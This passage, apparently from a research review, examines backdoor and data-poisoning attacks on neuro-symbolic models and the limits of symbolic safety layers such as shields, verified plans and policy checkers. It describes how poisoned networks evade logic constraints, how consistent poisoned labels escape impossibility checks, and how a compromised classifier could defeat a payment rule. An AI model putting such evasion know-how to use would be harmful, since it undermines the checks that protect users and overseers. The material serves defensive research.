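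In the driving task, the logic made a difference for only one of the four targets. These are the results for BadNet:

| Target | Occurs in the original data? | Neural | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | yes | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Stop | yes | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| No action | no | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Forward and stop | no | 99.7% | 0% |

The logic blocks only the outputs that its designers ruled out. The program never outputs commands to go forward and stop at the same time, so no trigger can produce that answer. The rules do allow "no action", meaning neither command, and the attack produced it almost every time, even though the original data contain no such example.

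An attacker would probably rather make the car drive forward when it should stop, which would be more dangerous than a contradictory command. The program has to allow "forward" because it is often correct. One rule forbids going forward if there is an obstacle, but the program relies on the network to detect obstacles, so a trigger that makes the network classify the road as clear satisfies the rule.

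### The network still learns the trigger

Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's outputs and found that the logic had not kept DeepProbLog's network from learning the trigger. The triggered images formed a separate cluster when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a smaller share than the neural model needed.

At 1% poisoning, neither model gave the attacker's sum noticeably more often than chance. The attack's success rate on the neural model rose to between 46% and 97% at 5% poisoning, depending on the target, and to at least 99.8% at 10%. Its success rate on DeepProbLog stayed at about 10% or less, although DeepProbLog's encoder separated the triggered images more and more clearly.

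The backdoor therefore remains in the network even if the program blocks the attacker's target, which could matter if an engineer reuses the network or edits the rules. A network that reads every triggered digit as 0 can rarely produce a sum of 0, but if someone connected it to the multiplication program, every triggered image would give a product of 0.

### Where the bound holds

Reachability limits the success rate if a trigger always makes the network report the same concept. An attacker might get around this by planting several triggers. With one for each digit, an attacker who could see the clean digit could pick the trigger that gives the desired answer. A sum of 9 would then be possible every time instead of one time in ten, but a product of 13 would remain impossible because no two digits multiply to 13.

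The bound also depends on a clean input that the attacker can't influence. An attacker who could change both inputs could reach any answer that the program can derive. The driving task has no trusted input, so its bound is 100% for every permitted target. Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted context to such tasks, which would reduce the number of answers the attacker can reach. They didn't test multiple triggers or tasks with several images.

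An attacker who doesn't know how common each clean input is can estimate reachability by treating them all as equally likely. Corallo and colleagues suggest that this gives an approximate upper limit on the attack's success rate, but it was too low for T-shirts. Four of the ten types of clothing go with a T-shirt, so the estimate is 40%, yet the four attacks succeeded 50.8% of the time on average. Trousers and bags go with many things, so they appear often as clean items. The four suitable types made up about 60% of the clean items in the test, and reachability calculated from the true frequencies was 60.5%.

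Some comparisons with the bound are also harder to interpret because the published averages include FTrojan, which failed against both models. For a product of 0, the average success rate is 76.6%, well below the bound of 100%, but it is 95.8% without FTrojan. In the driving task, the summary gives averages of 61% to 68% for the three permitted targets, but the results for the individual attacks average 83% to 85%. The zeros are the most reliable part of the comparison because they follow from the program itself and every trigger produced them.

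### Labels that agree with the arithmetic

Five June 2025 bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested similar attacks. They are small studies, and several used a single random seed, so their results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

Langeveld (2025), in *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, attacked DeepProbLog on the addition of two handwritten digits. Langeveld labelled each poisoned pair as if the triggered digit were a 0, rather than giving every pair the same sum. A triggered 1 with a 4, for example, was labelled 4 instead of 5. Every poisoned example therefore required the model to misread the triggered digit as a 0. With a patch of three by three pixels on 10% of the data, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the model was still 92% accurate on clean images.

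Attacks aimed at a fixed sum never exceeded 10.1% on this same system and kind of task. Here the attacker gives up control of the exact answer but can still make every triggered sum too low by the value of the digit.

Consistent labels would also be harder to detect. A defender could use the program to look for training labels that are impossible given the clean input. In the experiments by Corallo and colleagues, this check would flag every example with a poisoned product of 13 and about nine in ten with a poisoned sum of 0. It would flag none of Langeveld's poisoned examples, since some pair of digits adds up to each label.

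Langeveld also calculated a theoretical upper bound on the risk of reasoning shortcuts and suggested that it might help reveal a backdoor. For addition, however, the bound was nearly the same for the best clean model (5.6085) and the best poisoned one (5.6074). Tuning the clean model for accuracy had changed the bound far more, from 4.641 to 5.6085.

### Logic Tensor Networks

DeepProbLog derives every answer through its logic program. Logic Tensor Networks instead turn rules into formulas whose truth ranges from 0 to 1, and train a network to make those formulas as true as possible.

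Guranda (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, trained such a system to add two digits, using 3,000 pairs of images. The poisoned labels treated each triggered digit as a 1. The trigger was a white square, and its size, its position and the number of images that carried it all mattered:

| Trigger | Images with the trigger | Accuracy | Attack success |
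|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels, corner | one | 90% | 12% |
| 6 × 6 pixels, corner | one | 98% | 93% |
| 4 × 4 pixels, centre | one | 90% | 89% |
| 6 × 6 pixels, centre | one | 95% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 pixels, centre | both | 95% | 0% |

The last row makes the system look more robust than it was. Guranda counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the triggered digits as 1s. When both images carried the trigger, the training data gave only the sum of the two digits, 2, which could also come from 0 and 2. The network didn't learn to classify them as 1s, but it still gave the attacker's sum of 2 in 45% of cases.

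In two-digit addition, some triggers in the corner reduced the model's accuracy to 0.3%, which makes them poor backdoors because an operator would notice the failure immediately. A central square of six by six pixels on the tens digits was much harder to notice because the model remained 95% accurate, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. A smaller central square initially had some effect, but its success rate had fallen to 3% after 100 rounds of training.

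Chiru (2025), in *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who alters training images but leaves their labels correct. The attack almost never succeeded on addition. On a task that asks for the remainder after dividing one digit by another, it succeeded at most about 15% of the time. When the attacker also changed the labels, the success rate rose to about 75%. It is unclear whether this stronger attack would be noticed, because the thesis reports in one place that accuracy on clean images was unaffected and in another that accuracy fell by 12%.

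### Rules that only add a penalty

Semantic loss uses logic in a weaker way because, as in NeuroShield, breaking a rule only adds a penalty during training, and no program checks the outputs afterwards. Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, applied it to celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. The attacker wanted the network to report a moustache on every face with the trigger. In the table, balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on attributes that are present and on those that are absent, so random guessing would score 50%.

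| Training | Attack success | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.8% | about 77% |
| 48 rules, none about moustaches | 99.5% | about 77% |
| 50 rules, some about moustaches | 68.1% | about 77% |
| The same 50 rules, with ten times the penalty | 9.4% | 63.2% |

Rules helped only if they mentioned the attribute the attacker targeted. The attacker had added "moustache" to the labels of many women and clean-shaven men without changing their other labels, which conflicted with rules linking moustaches to other attributes. An attacker who also changed the related labels would avoid much of this conflict, but Becerra Merodio did not test that. A heavier penalty made the rules more effective but greatly reduced accuracy. Each result comes from one seed, and the success rate ranged from 68% to 78% when only the trigger's size and position changed, so small differences mean little.

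The quality of the rules matters too. Hamar (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, used WaNet to make a network describe animals as an impossible creature that has hooves and flippers and can fly. Neither rules taken automatically from correlations in the data nor a set of about 500 automatically generated implications gave much protection. The attack became clearly less successful only after Hamar filtered the implications down to about 300, partly by hand. When a fifth of the training images were poisoned instead of a tenth, the network learned the impossible combination despite the rules.

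## Safety designs that rely on a symbolic part

DeepProbLog's program ruled out some of the attacker's targets even though the attacker had corrupted the network. Hybrid safety architectures deliberately divide the work this way, using explicit rules or proofs to keep a learned model's behaviour within limits. Examples include shields that block unsafe actions during trial-and-error learning, "guaranteed safe AI", and programs that check a language model's answers or actions against written rules. In all of these, a proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't show that the premises are true, and they may come from a sensor, a database or another learned model.

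### A payment rule with one learned condition

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A short program releases a payment only if the amount is under $1,000, the recipient is on a fixed list, and a learned classifier does not flag it as fraud. If an attacker compromises the classifier so that it never flags fraud, the program still enforces the first two conditions. The company can therefore lose at most $999.99 per payment, and only to someone on the list.

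The company can calculate this by assuming that the classifier may give any answer and checking what the other conditions allow. It doesn't need to know how the attack works or how accurate the classifier used to be. Reachability, the measure used for DeepProbLog, is based on a similar idea.

The limit applies to each payment separately, so the company could lose almost $100,000 over a hundred payments. If it also capped total payments at $5,000 a day, it could not lose more than that in a day.

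How the program combines the conditions also matters. If it released a payment when the amount was under $1,000 *or* the classifier reported a very low risk, a compromised classifier could remove the limit. With "and", the rules would still limit wrongful payments, but a classifier that always reported fraud would stop every payment.

The fixed conditions also depend on assumptions, such as the supplier list being accurate. If the list contains a false supplier, the program will follow its rules correctly and still pay the wrong person.

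### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add a shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. They claim that the system obeys its safety specification during and after learning, "regardless of how fast the learning process converges".

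One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100. It also keeps the valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3.

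To compute the shield, a program treats the task as a game in which the environment may do anything a simplified model of it allows. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield permits exactly those actions after which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does.

The proof assumes that the model covers everything the real environment can do. If the environment does something the model excludes, the controller wins the game. The proof therefore establishes that the specification can fail only after the environment has departed from the model. If the inflow could actually reach three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. A gauge that read five litres too low would be just as harmful, because the shield could open the valve when the actual level was 98 litres. The shield also permits every action once it receives a reading that the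 model excludes.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the submarine game Seaquest. The shielded learners broke no safety rules and earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Building a shield took two seconds or less in the experiments for which they report computing time.

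These tests provide little evidence about attacks on perception. In Seaquest, the learner received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would need sensors, which can fail or be attacked.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main drawback of their method, but consider it unavoidable, because without one nobody can know which actions are safe. The model can leave out a lot, however. For example, the model for the tank's shield needs to include limits on the flow of water but not the heater's energy use, which the learner can discover.

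### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of reasoning to much more capable systems, and to equip them with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
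- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

For the water tank, the flow limits are the world model, the rules about levels and valve settings are the specification, and the program that solves the game is the verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a research agenda for systems that act in the wider world, and it reports no experiments.

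The verifier may be the easiest component to trust. Finding a proof might take a powerful AI system, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so people don't have to trust the system that found the proof.

The other two components may contain learned parts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, while level 3 is a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, even if machine learning helped produce them. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks connect some of its concepts to the physical world. As with the specification network for stop signs, the proof doesn't cover these networks' mistakes.

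Some of these problems are easier to handle at the level of the whole system. A designer can define what counts as a collision, even though nobody can define correct object recognition for every possible image. The world model can describe a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier can check the specification against all of them. For example, the set might include a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to three metres a second. The drawback is that the car will drive more cautiously, because it has to be safe in all these cases.

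A world model can also include a probability that it is wrong. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each one. Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability that the system meets its specification in the real world at no less than

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. ε must also hold for the situations the system meets in use. An attacker who can steer the system towards situations that the model gets wrong can make the error rate much higher than it was in testing. Similarly, Polygraph tolerated random noise much better than noise designed to mislead it.

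Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup controller if any appear. Switching to a backup would be safer than the tank's shield, which stops blocking actions when its model fails. They also suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again, because a guarantee for a shorter period is easier to verify.

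### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (first version November 2025). A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which an expert can correct. Three language models then separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. If their translations agree, a solver checks whether the policy and the premises together imply the conclusion, and ARc approves the answer only if they do.

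In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. With the 40% senior discount, a visit costs $35.75 including fees and tax, but the park also sells credits for less than their face value. Using 15 credits lowers the discount to 25% but brings the total down to $35.34. ARc found this possibility and didn't approve the answer. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted it.

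An and colleagues claim that ARc "exceeds 99% soundness". In logic, a sound method never proves a false conclusion, but they use soundness to mean the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. Refusing to approve an answer therefore never lowers the score. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using uncorrected policy translations. In the table, recall is the share of valid answers that the checker approved. The last two rows show how hypothetical checkers would score on the same data.

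| Checker | Wrongful approvals (of 1,689 decisions) | Soundness | Recall | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| Approves everything | 558 | 67.0% | 100% | 33.0% |
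| Approves nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | none |

ARc made a third as many wrongful approvals as the three judges, mostly because it approved fewer than half as many answers. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in 13 for the judges. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favors systems that approve fewer answers. They chose it because a company wants to know how often a request leads to a wrongful approval, and the company can send unapproved answers to a person or have the chatbot revise them.

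ARc's advantage was much larger when a language model revised each rejected answer up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. The source documents did not contain answers to 14 of the questions. ARc eventually approved an answer to one of these, the three judges approved answers to nine, and three other checkers approved answers to all 14. This is a harder test than a single decision because repeated revision in effect searches for an answer that the checker will accept, but 14 questions is a very small sample.

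Human corrections to the translated policy also helped. On an airline's refund policy, they reduced wrongful approvals from two to zero in 62 tests and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. The corrections took several hours, and the people making them had already seen about two-thirds of the tests. The language model had missed exceptions that appeared later in the document. Its rules denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but also promised one to passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The policy itself was also unclear about whether passengers could claim a refund for a five-hour delay if they had travelled anyway, and a solver could not resolve that ambiguity.

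### Rules for an agent's actions

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate a written policy into rules. A program with no learned parts then checks every tool call an agent makes against those rules. The program takes its facts only from the tools' results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims.

With the rules in place, the share of the agent's record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in a simulation of airline customer service, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail simulation. The agent completed at least as many tasks as before. If one confirmation from the customer can cover several changes, the original airline rate is only 36.8%, so the improvement is smaller. The figures also include only violations of clauses in a reference version of the policy, so they would exclude violations of anything that this version left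 out.

Among the translated candidate rules, 37% of those for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer were defective. For example, the instruction to authenticate users before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. NOMOS repaired or rejected such rules automatically. During development, another rule passed these checks but blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in conversations where the agent had completed its task. Yu and colleagues could detect it by replaying old conversations. People are likely to notice a rule that is too strict because it stops legitimate work, but a rule that is missing or too weak causes no such disruption.

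*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. The program verifier Dafny must prove that every tool call meets that tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible execution follows the policy. The proof relies on a description of what each tool does. If the description of a cancellation tool left out the fee it charges, a plan could pass verification and still break a rule about charges.

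Programmers can avoid translation errors by writing the rules themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python checks on a tool call's details and the database's state, much like the first two conditions of the payment rule. Yu and colleagues report that four such checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. However, someone has to write and maintain every rule.

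### The dispute over what the guarantees cover

Agiollo and Omicini observed in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2023) that most work on neural-symbolic systems focused on predictive performance and reasoning, and that few researchers had tried to make the systems more trustworthy. They called for definitions of trust designed for these systems. Corallo and colleagues, who include Agiollo, summarise the paper as a call to evaluate how the neural and symbolic parts are connected.

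Corallo and colleagues also summarise a 2026 paper by Manoj Parmar, which argues that neural-symbolic systems are not inherently safe. Parmar divides their attack surface into perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data. Neither work tests how existing systems respond to poisoned training data, but experiments on DeepProbLog and knowledge graphs suggest that attackers can exploit several of these layers. A symbolic part can even make errors worse. In an example from Teso, applying a true constraint caused a second digit to be misread after the first.

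The safety designs also take in outside information at several points:

| Design | Perception | Translation into logic | Learned models | Stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule | payment details | a programmer writes the rule | fraud classifier | recipient list |
| Shield | sensor readings | engineers write the specification | none in the shield itself | limits on the environment's behaviour |
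| Guaranteed safe AI | networks may recognise the specification's concepts | AI may help write the specification | parts of the world model | measurements of the world's current state |
| ARc | the user's description of their case | language models translate the policy and each answer | none apart from the translators | policy document |
| NOMOS | tool results and user messages | a language model translates the policy in advance | none when the rules run | tool descriptions and customer records |

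Researchers who favour symbolic methods recognise the problem. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement in meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that guarantees for learned systems often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

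*Position* (2026) argues that even a good enough language model could not replace symbolic verifiers. Its reason is that a language model's judgment gives only a probabilistic guarantee, whereas a reliable proof checker accepts only valid proofs, even when a language model has translated the problem. This is true, but the proof applies to the translated statement, which may differ from what the original text meant.

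Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, try to detect such differences by translating a statement into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again. If the two logical versions are equivalent, that is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because a model could misunderstand the text in the same way both times. The same applies to ARc's three translations.

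A more basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker. They also argue that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But people may be unable to audit a model that an AI system can plan with, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

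Dalrymple and colleagues' best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Anyone can measure the flow into a water tank and compare it with the model, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests may be hard even to list. They also recommend combining proofs with testing and other layers of protection.

The two sides therefore largely agree that a guarantee depends on its premises. They disagree about how often people can make the premises reliable enough, and the answer probably varies between designs. One way to compare designs is to assume that a vulnerable part may output anything and work out what is still guaranteed, as in the payment example. Monotone malware detectors do well by this standard, because adding content can't lower an app's score whatever the network inside has learned. If the tank's gauge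 gives false but plausible readings, the limits on the water level are no longer guaranteed, but the valve still keeps each setting for three seconds, because the shield doesn't need the gauge to enforce that rule. If all three of ARc's translators make the same mistake, nothing else limits what it may approve. A company could add a fixed rule that needs no translation, such as requiring a person to approve any refund over $500.
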